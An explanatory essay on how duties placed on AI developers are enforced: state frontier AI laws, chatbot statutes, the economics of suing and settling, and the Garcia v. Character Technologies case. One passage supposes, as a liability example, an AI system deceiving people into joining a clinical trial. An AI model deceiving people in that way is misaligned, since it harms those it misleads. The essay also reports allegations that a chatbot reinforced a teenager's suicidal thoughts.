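# Who enforces duties on AI developers when victims stop suing

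## The duties, the four enforcers and how victims drop out

AI developers owe legal duties under both older, more general law and recent statutes about AI. Under general law, for example, a manufacturer must not sell a dangerously defective product, and a business must not deceive its customers. The recent statutes include the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 of 2025. These duties have practical force only if someone can take a developer to court or fine it for a breach, and does so. The law very often leaves enforcement to the victim. But victims settle, give up or never sue, and legislatures sometimes give the job to someone else: a group of victims suing together, a state's attorney general, or a permanent agency.

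### Whom a breach hurts

Some breaches injure an identifiable person. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, the parents know who suffered, which product was involved and which company ran it, and the loss is grave enough for a lawyer to take the case. California's SB 243 addresses this kind of harm by requiring operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm. The statute, reproduced in the AI law archive AGORA as *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), defines these chatbots as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations.

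Breaches of privacy and consumer law usually cause diffuse harm, which is spread over so many people that none loses enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. If a developer misleads two million subscribers about what its product does, and each overpays by five dollars, the total loss is $10 million, but no subscriber would pay a court's filing fee to recover five dollars.

A third group of duties concerns harm that has not happened and may never happen. SB 53 is the main American example. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it handles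 catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. If a company promises in its framework to guard its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and then neglects to, nobody loses anything unless someone steals the weights and uses them.

One event can breach more than one kind of duty. If a developer loses control of a model and someone dies, the family may have a claim over the death. SB 53 also requires the developer to report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Failing to report it is a separate breach, which causes the family no further loss and is not cured by a settlement with them.

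### Who starts a case, pays for it, ends it and keeps the money

An individual lawsuit begins when a victim decides to sue. The victim needs a legal ground, which may be a judge-made claim such as negligence or a private right of action, a statute's permission for private persons, usually those harmed, to sue over a breach of it. The victim also needs standing, a sufficient stake in the matter, which in US federal courts usually means a concrete injury. The victim must sue within the limitation period, after which nobody can bring the claim. The plaintiff pays the costs, although lawyers in injury cases often work for a share of the winnings, and SB 243 lets a successful plaintiff recover reasonable lawyers' fees from the operator. The plaintiff can end the case at almost any point, normally without the judge's permission (settlements on behalf of children are a common exception), and keeps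 the money left after the lawyer's share.

In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A law firm typically advances the costs and hopes for a fee out of the recovery, so even a five-dollar loss can reach court. The named plaintiffs and their lawyers negotiate any settlement. In US federal court, a judge must approve a settlement that binds the class, because it ends the claims of people who took no part in the negotiations. The class members receive the money left after the lawyers' fee, and amounts too small to distribute sometimes go to a charity.

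An attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer and can sue in the state's name without a victim as plaintiff. The state pays for the case, and the attorney general decides when to end it, often through a consent judgment. This is a settlement that a court enters as its own order so that it can punish a breach. The usual remedy is a civil penalty, which the defendant pays to the state regardless of what any victim lost, though some statutes also let attorneys general win refunds for consumers. Where the penalty goes within the state varies. Illinois's frontier law, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, sends it to a fund that bears the attorney general's name, which gives the office some financial reason to bring cases.

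A standing regulator is a permanent agency with its own staff and powers to inspect, demand information and impose or seek penalties. It can open a case before anyone complains and can later close it, and the penalties ordinarily go to the public treasury. Its budget comes from taxes or from the firms it oversees. Under the amending bill published by the New York State Senate, large frontier developers will share the operating costs of the office that will administer the state's frontier law.

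The citizen suit is a hybrid in which a private person or group sues to enforce a public statute, typically seeking a court order and penalties paid to the treasury. No American frontier AI law allows citizen suits so far.

### How victims drop out

The most visible way victims drop out is by settling. The company pays, and the claimant signs a release giving up the right to sue over the matter. The court then never decides whether the company broke the law, so the next victim has no ruling to rely on. The release covers the claimant's own loss. The settlement does not oblige the company to change its product unless the claimant bargained for that too, and then the claimant may be the only person entitled to enforce the promise.

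Other victims lose interest, or run out of time or money. A contested case against a large company can take years, during which the plaintiff must hand over private records, sit through questioning and repeatedly recount the injury. People fall ill, move away or decide they no longer want to live with the lawsuit. Some lose their lawyer when the likely costs exceed the likely award. A victim who drops a case intending to refile may find that the limitation period has run out, in which case the company pays nothing.

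The largest group of victims probably never sues, because their losses are small. Legislatures can partly remedy this by setting a minimum award that does not depend on what the victim lost. SB 243 gives a successful plaintiff actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier California statute on bots, SB 1001, relied on state enforcement, and a commentary in the National Law Review called the change to private suits "a game-changer". But $1,000 is still small compared with the cost of a contested case, so whether victims sue depends heavily on the fee award and on whether a lawyer can combine many claims. Victims who never sue are also hard to count because, unlike those who settle or abandon a lawsuit, they leave no court record.

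Public enforcers can drop out too. An attorney general may settle for a small sum, run short of staff or lose an election. But a victim cannot end the state's case, and a release signed by a victim does not generally waive the state's claim to a penalty.

### Who may enforce the current AI laws

The position in December 2026 under five laws is as follows.

| Law | Who can start a case | Most a breach can cost | Can a victim sue under it? |
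|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (frontier developers) | Attorney general only | $1 million per violation | No such right in the text; employees can sue over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (frontier developers; from January 1, 2027) | Attorney general; a financial services office, but only over disclosure statements and fees | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day from the office, plus unpaid fees | No, expressly |
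| Illinois SB 315 (frontier developers; from January 1, 2027) | Attorney general; the state emergency agency, but only over disclosure statements and fees | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day from the agency, plus unpaid fees | No, expressly |
| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Anyone who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees and a court order | Yes |
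| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | European Commission, acting through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No; approved consumer bodies can sue under a separate directive |

A breach of a safety framework has no victim with a concrete injury, so the legislatures behind the three state frontier laws gave the main penalties to their attorneys general and kept private plaintiffs out. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right of action, whereas California reserves the penalty to its attorney general without a comparable disclaimer. That leaves some room to argue that private plaintiffs can sue in California, because the state's general Unfair Competition Law allows people who have lost money or property to sue over business practices that break other statutes. However, few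 people will have lost money through an unpublished safety document.

California also lets one group of private plaintiffs sue. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation, and the court can award them their lawyers' fees. These lawsuits protect the people who bring evidence, but recovering the penalty for the violation they reported is still up to the attorney general.

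SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives in full, applies only to "a large frontier developer". A frontier developer with revenues of $400 million therefore faces no civil penalty under the chapter for ignoring these duties. The New York and Illinois penalty clauses have the same limit.

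For the companies the clauses do cover, the penalties are small relative to revenue. A large frontier developer by definition has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the $1 million maximum is less than 0.2% of that per violation. The EU maximum starts at €15 million and rises with company size.

The two state agencies have limited power to punish developers. After notice and a hearing, New York's office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day without a proper disclosure statement, a filing that mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The office cannot itself fine a company for abandoning its safety framework. It can write rules, and it must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general. It is unclear whether the attorney general can then seek court orders as well as penalties. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, lists both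 in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, but the violations section of the amending bill provides only for penalties.

SB 243 has the opposite arrangement. It lets people who suffer an injury in fact sue but names no public enforcer, which suits some of its duties badly. A family whose child came to harm has a clear route to court. But from July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services, and it is hard to think of anyone who would suffer an injury in fact if an operator failed to file the report.

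California has since moved towards using both kinds of enforcer for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", on September 10, 2026. According to the official digest reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the law allows suits by certain public prosecutors and by a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for that child. SB 1119 adds risk assessments and independent audits. It also deletes SB 243's special duties towards users whom the operator knows to be minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. The replacement safeguards begin on July 1, 2027. If SB 1119 takes effect on the January 1 after signature, as most California bills do, some of the old protections will lapse about six months before the new ones begin.

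A legislature can also divide enforcement of a single statute. New York did so in its general consumer law, which covers AI companies like any other business. As Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices Act* explains, private persons can sue over deceptive acts, but only the attorney general can sue over unfair or abusive ones.

In the EU, only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the Act allows it to impose fines from August 2, 2026. National authorities enforce most of the rules on particular AI systems. Individuals can complain to those authorities, but they must seek compensation under other laws, such as national product liability rules.

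### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, and both Congress and the president have tried to use that power against state AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) described the order as an attempt to wrest control of AI regulation from the states. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

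States kept legislating after the order. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act days later and its final version on March 27, 2026. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois had created what is essentially a national framework "even without federal action". On October 22, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, still described the three states' laws as how the states "are governing" frontier models, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). This evidence suggests that federal action had not displaced any of the three laws by late October 2026, and California had extended its chatbot rules in September.

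The frontier laws leave room for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York also allow their agencies to designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as their own, which a developer may then follow instead. In Illinois, compliance with a designated federal standard can satisfy the whole act, provided that the standard also requires independent audits. In all three states, a developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it has violated the state's act, so the attorney general can still sue. But a federal law that preempted these duties outright and removed the attorney general's power would leave nobody in the state to enforce them, because private parties cannot. An injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim unless Congress preempted that too.

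## Estimating whether anyone will sue and keep suing

A rough estimate of whether victims will enforce a duty needs three numbers: the chance that a victim wins (p), the damages a court would then award (D) and the victim's own legal costs (c). A victim who cares only about money and is indifferent to risk sues if pD > c. With a 50 percent chance of winning $100,000, for example, this victim sues if the lawsuit costs less than $50,000.

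Steven Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, suggests a plausible minimum for c. A lawyer who charges $250 an hour and needs 20 hours to start a case costs $5,000, not counting the client's time. Someone certain to win would therefore not sue over a smaller loss, and someone with an even chance would sue only over a loss of more than $10,000. A lawyer working for a share of the winnings makes a similar calculation, with that share in place of D.

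### Why a victim carries on or gives up

Legal costs arrive in stages, and at each stage only the costs still to come should affect a victim's decision to continue. *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare* (Shavell, 2026) gives an example in which a victim must spend $45,000 on finding a lawyer and gathering facts, and then $60,000 on a trial that is certain to yield $100,000. The total cost is $105,000, so a victim who expected to go to trial would never start. But once the victim has spent the first $45,000, a trial would bring in a net $40,000, so the threat to go to trial is credible. The defendant would have to pay the $100,000 plus $65,000 in its own trial costs, so it would rather settle for anything up to $165,000. If the victim expects a settlement of $90,000, it makes sense to spend the initial $45,000.

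In this example, the plaintiff sues only because the parties can settle. Settlement strengthens deterrence by making some defendants pay $90,000 who would otherwise have paid nothing, and weakens it by letting others pay $90,000 instead of facing a trial that would have cost them $165,000. Shavell concludes that settlement can either increase or decrease deterrence overall.

The example also shows how a good claim can stop being worth pursuing partway through a lawsuit. If the victim's remaining costs rise above $100,000, perhaps because the case needs more expert witnesses, the victim would lose money by going to trial even if they were certain to win. The defendant can then refuse to pay anything. Some victims who appear to lose interest in their lawsuits may be responding to a rise in costs like this.

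### The settlement range

Suppose both sides agree on p and D. The least the victim will accept is what a trial is worth to the victim after costs, and the most the developer will pay is what a trial would cost it in total. A settlement can therefore fall anywhere between

pD − c(victim) and pD + c(developer),

where c now means each side's cost of going to trial. The width of the range is the two sides' combined trial costs, which is the money they save by settling.

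Cases A, B and C below are illustrations with invented numbers. In Case A, a chatbot has seriously harmed a child. The family has a 40 percent chance of winning $5 million in court, and a trial would cost the family $0.5 million and the developer $1.5 million. The expected award is 0.4 × $5 million = $2 million, so the family will accept any settlement above $1.5 million and the developer will pay up to $3.5 million.

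Suppose that losing would also expose the developer to $40 million in later claims, because other families could rely on the ruling. The developer's ceiling rises by 0.4 × $40 million = $16 million, to $19.5 million. The family's floor stays at $1.5 million, since it receives nothing from other people's claims. If the two sides split the range evenly, the settlement rises from $2.5 million to $10.5 million. The developer and the family both gain from settling, even though the case might have helped the other families. The developer's ceiling rises only to the extent that losing would cause the later claims. If the other families would sue and win anyway, settling with the first saves the developer nothing on their claims.

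The two sides may disagree about the odds, but Shavell shows that an acceptable settlement still exists unless the victim's estimate of the expected award exceeds the defendant's by more than their combined trial costs. In Case A, without the later claims, those costs are $2 million, or 40 percent of the award. A family that puts its chance of winning at 70 percent can therefore still settle with a developer that puts the family's chance at 35 percent. With the $40 million in later claims also at stake, the two sides can disagree even more and still settle. Even if the family were certain of winning, a deal would be impossible only if the developer put its own chance of losing below about 7 percent.

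The desire for secrecy can further raise the maximum a defendant will pay to settle. Shavell points out that a company with a defective product may pay extra to keep the defect from coming out at trial, while the victim may not much care whether the public learns of it.

The legal scholar Marc Galanter described this imbalance in a 1974 essay on why the "haves" come out ahead in court, distinguishing "repeat players" from "one-shotters". *Do Repeat Players Behave Differently in Russia?* (1999) uses his definition of a repeat player as a party with little at stake in any single case and enough resources to pursue its long-run interests. An AI developer facing a stream of similar claims fits this description. A one-shotter, such as an injured family, needs a good result in the case at hand. *Do the Haves Still Come Out Ahead?* summarizes Galanter's argument that repeat players can "play for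 rules" by quietly settling cases in which they expect a bad ruling and fighting others to set precedent. If developers do this, the published rulings will favor them more than the full set of disputes would justify.

But a repeat player may also refuse to settle when a one-shotter would, because an easy settlement encourages the next claimant. If word of a payout in Case A would attract another $5 million in claims, the most the developer would pay to settle falls from $19.5 million to $14.5 million. The plaintiff's law firm may also be a repeat player, even if the plaintiff is not.

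Researchers disagree about how well the evidence supports Galanter. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* reports that a large body of studies confirms that repeat players are relatively successful. But many of those studies only compare organizations with individuals, and organizations usually have more money as well as more experience. *A Classic at 25*, a critical assessment of the literature that Galanter inspired, argues that nobody has yet shown that repeat playing itself matters in litigation. The arithmetic of Case A requires only that the defendant have more at stake in the ruling than the plaintiff does, so it does not depend on who is right.

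### Losses too small to sue over

In Case B, a developer's billing fault costs two million users $3 each, and a suit costs $5,000. Even a user certain to win would lose $4,997 by suing, so nobody sues alone, and the developer keeps $6 million unless a class action combines the claims.

Awarding lawyers' fees to successful plaintiffs is of limited help, because a user who recovers the full $5,000 on winning still bears it on losing. The user comes out ahead on average only if p(D + c) > c. With $3 at stake, the user must be more than 99.9 percent sure of winning. A minimum award of $1,000, as in California's SB 243, lowers the required chance to 83 percent for a single violation. That makes a clear breach worth suing over, but a lawyer would hesitate to bring a new or disputed claim.

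However, making it easier to sue is not always an improvement. Shavell identifies two gaps between what is worthwhile for a plaintiff and for society. The first is that plaintiffs ignore the costs a lawsuit imposes on the defendant and the courts, so they sue too often. In US tort cases (lawsuits over wrongful injury) in 2000, the victims' side bore only about half of both sides' combined legal costs. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident costs the victim $10,000, suing costs $3,000 and defending costs $2,000, but no precaution could make accidents rarer. Every victim sues, and society spends $5,000 each time just to move money from one party to another.

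The second gap is that plaintiffs ignore the deterrence their lawsuits create. In Shavell's example, each accident costs the victim $1,000, and legal costs are the same as before. Injurers could cut the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 1 percent by spending $10. No victim will spend $3,000 to recover $1,000, so injurers take no precautions, and the expected loss is $100 per potential accident. If victims did sue, injurers would spend the $10, and the total expected cost, including lawyers, would fall to $70.

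The general test is whether the harm that the threat of suit prevents, minus the cost of precautions, exceeds all parties' expected legal costs. In the second example, the threat prevents $90 of expected harm for $10 in precautions, a net gain of $80, which exceeds the $50 in expected legal costs. A victim deciding whether to sue has no reason to make this calculation, but a legislature does. It must then estimate how developers will respond to the threat of lawsuits, which is much harder to measure than legal fees.

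### Breaches that hurt nobody

In Case C, a frontier developer ignores a commitment in its published safety framework. The breach saves it $5 million and hurts nobody. D is zero, so no victim will sue, however little a suit costs. Suppose the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of at most $1 million, the limit for one violation in California. Even if the state is certain to catch the breach and win, the developer still gains at least $4 million.

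A single penalty cannot outweigh the $5 million saving, however diligent the attorney general is, but the penalties could if a court counted several violations. It would take six violations in California and three in New York or Illinois, where the maximum penalty is higher for later violations. Bad publicity or the loss of a government contract might also outweigh the saving.

Because enforcement is rarely certain, the state needs a larger penalty. If the chance of paying is one in four, the penalty must exceed $20 million to outweigh the $5 million gain. The standard formula starts from the harm instead of the gain. In *law, public enforcement of*, an entry in an economics dictionary, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) give the ideal fine as h/p, where h is the harm and p is now the chance that the state detects and fines the violator. For a dangerous act that may never cause an accident, h is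 the expected harm. If a safety breach created a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm would be $100 million, and with a one in four chance of enforcement the fine should be $400 million.

Penalties for dangerous acts can also deter companies that could never pay for a disaster. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, considers an act that earns someone 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law imposes a penalty only after harm occurs, it deters only people with assets of at least 500, because a 10 percent chance of losing less than that is an expected loss of under 50. If the law penalizes the act itself, with certainty, it can deter anyone who has 50 to lose.

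High penalties create a new problem if private parties keep the money, because they encourage too much enforcement. Landes and Posner made this argument in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974), replying to a proposal by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler to let private enforcers catch violators and keep the fines. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a breach does $100,000 of harm and an agency catches one violator in ten. A $1 million fine makes the expected fine equal to the harm without any more spending on detection. But a private firm that keeps the fine would spend up to $1 million to catch one more violator. As more firms enter the business, the chance of detection rises and the expected fine exceeds the harm. A public agency doesn't have to pursue every fine that would exceed the cost of collecting it.

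That argument counts against letting private plaintiffs collect large penalties for technical breaches. But it compares private enforcers with an ideally run agency, so it doesn't show whether they would do better than an attorney general's office with too few lawyers.

### When liability works better than regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four factors that determine whether society should control a risk by making people pay for harm they cause or by regulating their conduct in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

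Liability often makes better use of what developers know. A developer that expects to pay for injuries will choose precautions based on its knowledge of its own models, whereas a regulator that knows less may demand the wrong ones. Regulation has the advantage when a company could pay for only a fraction of the harm or expects nobody to sue, because the company then has too little reason to be careful. Liability usually costs less to run, because courts become involved only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to watch companies that may never cause any harm.

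Liability works fairly well for the chatbot injury in Case A, because the family knows whom to sue and the developer can pay. Its main weakness there is that the developer can also pay the family to drop the suit. In Case B, the developer won't be sued unless someone combines the claims, and in Case C it won't be sued at all. A catastrophe is the hardest problem, because frontier developers probably know more than any regulator about how their models might cause one, but none could pay for the damage.

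A legislature can use both liability and regulation. Shavell's companion model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and the threat of liability is too weak when injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay.

### The case for liability for catastrophic AI risk

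*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), argues for relying mainly on liability. Training and deploying advanced AI puts other people at risk, and developers do not bear the full cost. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace to a particular system and company than climate damage is to a particular emitter. Making developers pay for those harms would then push them to find new safety methods, including ones no regulator has thought of.

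Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that existing law falls short of this in two ways. Victims usually have to prove negligence, which means identifying a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the injury. Weil would apply strict liability to some AI harms, so that victims could win without proving negligence. This would raise p and lower c in the formula.

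Damages also fall short when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. No court can collect damages after human extinction, and a much smaller disaster could still bankrupt the company responsible. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation is not feasible. This is an extreme form of what economists call the judgment-proof problem. A developer with $50 billion in assets and a 0.2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm has an expected liability of at most $100 million, although the expected harm is $2 billion.

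Weil proposes charging for that risk in advance, by awarding punitive damages (money beyond what compensates the victim) in cases where a smaller harm could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm, which makes the expected harm $2 billion. Each of the 100 therefore receives a further $20 million in punitive damages.

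In Case A, only the developer's settlement ceiling rises, because the family has no claim to the $40 million. Weil's proposal usefully raises the plaintiffs' floor too, because the punitive damages go to them. The developer could still settle, but if the trial participants had a 40 percent chance of winning, they would together reject anything below about $804 million, less their trial costs.

The example assumes that a dangerous deployment reliably leads to a near miss. If only one such deployment in ten led to a successful lawsuit, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for creating $2 billion of expected harm. The h/p formula would then require punitive damages ten times higher, at $20 billion, which could itself bankrupt many developers. Weil accepts that liability works poorly if companies expect few near misses.

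He also concedes that the proposal needs a change in the law. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and courts resist awards that are many times the compensation. In his example, the award is 200 times the compensation. He would prefer legislatures to act in advance and require developers to carry liability insurance that scales with how dangerous their models could be. He presented the same framework at Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). A developer that could neither buy insurance nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy, so an insurer's refusal would have much the same effect as a regulator's refusal of a license. It is unclear whether insurers would offer this cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses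 seen so far, but it treats catastrophic risks separately.

Weil was answering van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, whose *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) gives tort law a subsidiary role. By his account, they doubt that tort law can deal with very large harms and fear that strict liability would hold back innovation. One of them has since raised an objection that seems to me more damaging.

 

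Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks, because what they find could help a plaintiff. Yet society depends on developers to discover those risks. He still wants courts to develop negligence law, for instance by letting a case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model behaves much as a criminal would. But he concludes that liability alone is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", and that government bodies or neutral experts must check developers' safety work in advance.

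A jury would also have to put a number on a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that regulators must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and before seeing how the system fails. That answer is fair when there has been a failure the jury can examine, but it does not help with Case C, in which nobody has been hurt and no case will reach a jury.

### Limits of the arithmetic

For AI, the numbers that go into these formulas are mostly guesses. Courts have only recently begun to hear the first large group of injury claims over AI models, so there are few verdicts from which to estimate p. An error in p can change the prediction. If the family's chance of winning in Case A is 10 percent instead of 40, its expected award only equals its trial costs, and the developer can ignore the claim.

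The formulas also cannot predict where in the range a settlement will fall. More elaborate models produce a figure, but Shavell warns that they rest on essentially arbitrary assumptions about who makes the offers and how many rounds of bargaining there are. Court statistics are of limited help. About 90 percent of state cases and over 99 percent of federal cases end without a trial, but these figures include cases that plaintiffs dropped or judges dismissed, and they leave out disputes that the parties settled before filing.

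People also sue for reasons other than money. A bereaved parent may turn down $10 million because they want a public ruling, or may accept less to be done with the case. The families who sued the chatbot company Character.AI settled, but that alone doesn't show why they did.

The evidence that lawsuits make products safer is thin as well. Shavell's 2003 survey of the subject cites one of the few studies of product liability and deterrence, a 1988 study by George Priest that found no evidence that the amount of litigation affected injury or death rates. Companies may already be careful because they fear losing customers, in which case an extra lawsuit would do little to make them more careful. That reasoning is weaker when the victims never bought the product, such as victims of a cyberattack carried out with a stolen model.

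The sue-or-not formula does not apply to public enforcers. An attorney general does not personally keep the penalty or pay the legal costs, so comparing pD with c cannot predict whether the office will bring a case. The office's budget, its competing cases and the attorney general's political interests may matter more than the size of the penalty.

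## Relying on individual lawsuits

An individual lawsuit can fail to enforce a duty even when the victim has a good claim and enough money to pursue it, because a case can end at several points before a court decides whether the developer broke the law. Two cases from 2024 ended without establishing whether the defendants had done what they were accused of. A bereaved mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI, won most of the early rulings and then settled. Elon Musk, the world's richest person, sued OpenAI and took the case to a jury, which found that he had sued too late.

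### Where a lawsuit can end

A defendant usually first asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes for now that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they amount to a valid claim, so a plaintiff who wins at this stage has not yet proved anything. A federal judge must also dismiss the case if the plaintiff lacks standing. Someone who merely learns that a developer ignored its safety framework would lack standing.

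The limitation period can end a case at this stage too, or much later if the two sides disagree about when the period began. It also makes waiting for the result of someone else's lawsuit risky. Florida gives families two years to sue over a wrongful death. The first Character.AI case concerned a boy who died in February 2024, and news of the settlement came in January 2026. A Florida family that also lost a child in February 2024 and waited for the outcome of that case would have had only a few weeks left to sue.

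Cases that survive move on to discovery, where each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery is expensive and can reveal embarrassing internal messages, so both sides have more reason to settle. If the important facts are not in dispute, the judge can decide the case without a trial, by summary judgment.

A plaintiff may also find that the defendant has run out of money. In the United States, a company's bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against it. The plaintiffs must then file claims for a share of whatever the company has left, usually behind lenders who hold collateral. If there is little to share, few people will spend money proving what the company did. A state can generally continue a lawsuit that enforces its consumer protection or safety laws, but it cannot collect money from the company outside the bankruptcy.

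### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service where people create and talk to chatbots based on real or fictional characters. Two former Google engineers founded the company in 2021. According to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026), Google rehired both founders in August 2024 and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

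Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. In October 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in federal court in Florida. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

Garcia's claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and deceptive trade practices, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. The product liability claim was potentially the most important for other families, because a victim of a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the claim applies only to products, and McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain in *AI-Based Technologies and Products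 Liability Law* that for decades courts had generally treated software as a service and decided disputes about it under the user agreement.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than from the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had released something that created a foreseeable risk and they could control that risk. The claims against Google also survived, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of a defective product. The judge dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough and was aimed at her son rather than at her.

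The defendants' main constitutional argument was that the First Amendment barred the lawsuit. Judge Conway let them invoke their users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. He expected the defendants to challenge her on this again at summary judgment, when she would have evidence to consider. He also thinks the line between an app's design and its content isn't real, because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app expresses.

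A federal defendant that loses a motion to dismiss needs permission to appeal immediately. Character Technologies asked for it, with support from FIRE, a free speech organization. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* says that the issue mattered well beyond this lawsuit and that the ruling could stand unreviewed for years without an immediate appeal. Judge Conway refused permission in July 2025, partly because the case would go forward even if the appeals court disagreed with her, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025).

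The case went forward for only six more months. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The settlements covered five cases, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the court filings Nolan reviewed contained no admission of liability. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The final dismissal came in October 2026, two years after the complaint.

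### What the settlement left undecided

No jury considered whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death. No court decided whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, a question that could determine many other lawsuits, and no appeals court reviewed Judge Conway's reasoning. Other judges may follow her ruling but do not have to.

The ruling was still useful to later plaintiffs. McWaters and Stubblefield, who work at a law firm that defends companies, treat it as a leading example of courts applying product law to AI and list new wrongful death complaints against Google and OpenAI that make similar claims. Goldman had predicted that plaintiffs' lawyers would see it as encouragement to sue. But those plaintiffs must fight the speech argument from the beginning, and developers still don't know whether that argument would succeed.

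The one significant change for users came in October 2025, when Character.AI announced that it would ban people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots and introduce a new age-checking system. Nolan describes this as a response to mounting lawsuits and increasing regulatory scrutiny, including an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. Garcia's case therefore contributed to the change, though nobody can say how much. The settlement probably did not cause the ban, which was announced about ten weeks before the settlement became public. The undisclosed terms might have obliged the company to keep the ban, but other children's parents would have had no obvious way to enforce a promise in a private contract.

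### The states and the bankruptcy

Garcia's lawsuit also prompted several states to investigate Character.AI. They found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). State action continued after the families settled. Kentucky's complaint against the company and its founders is dated January 8, 2026, the day after the settlement became public.

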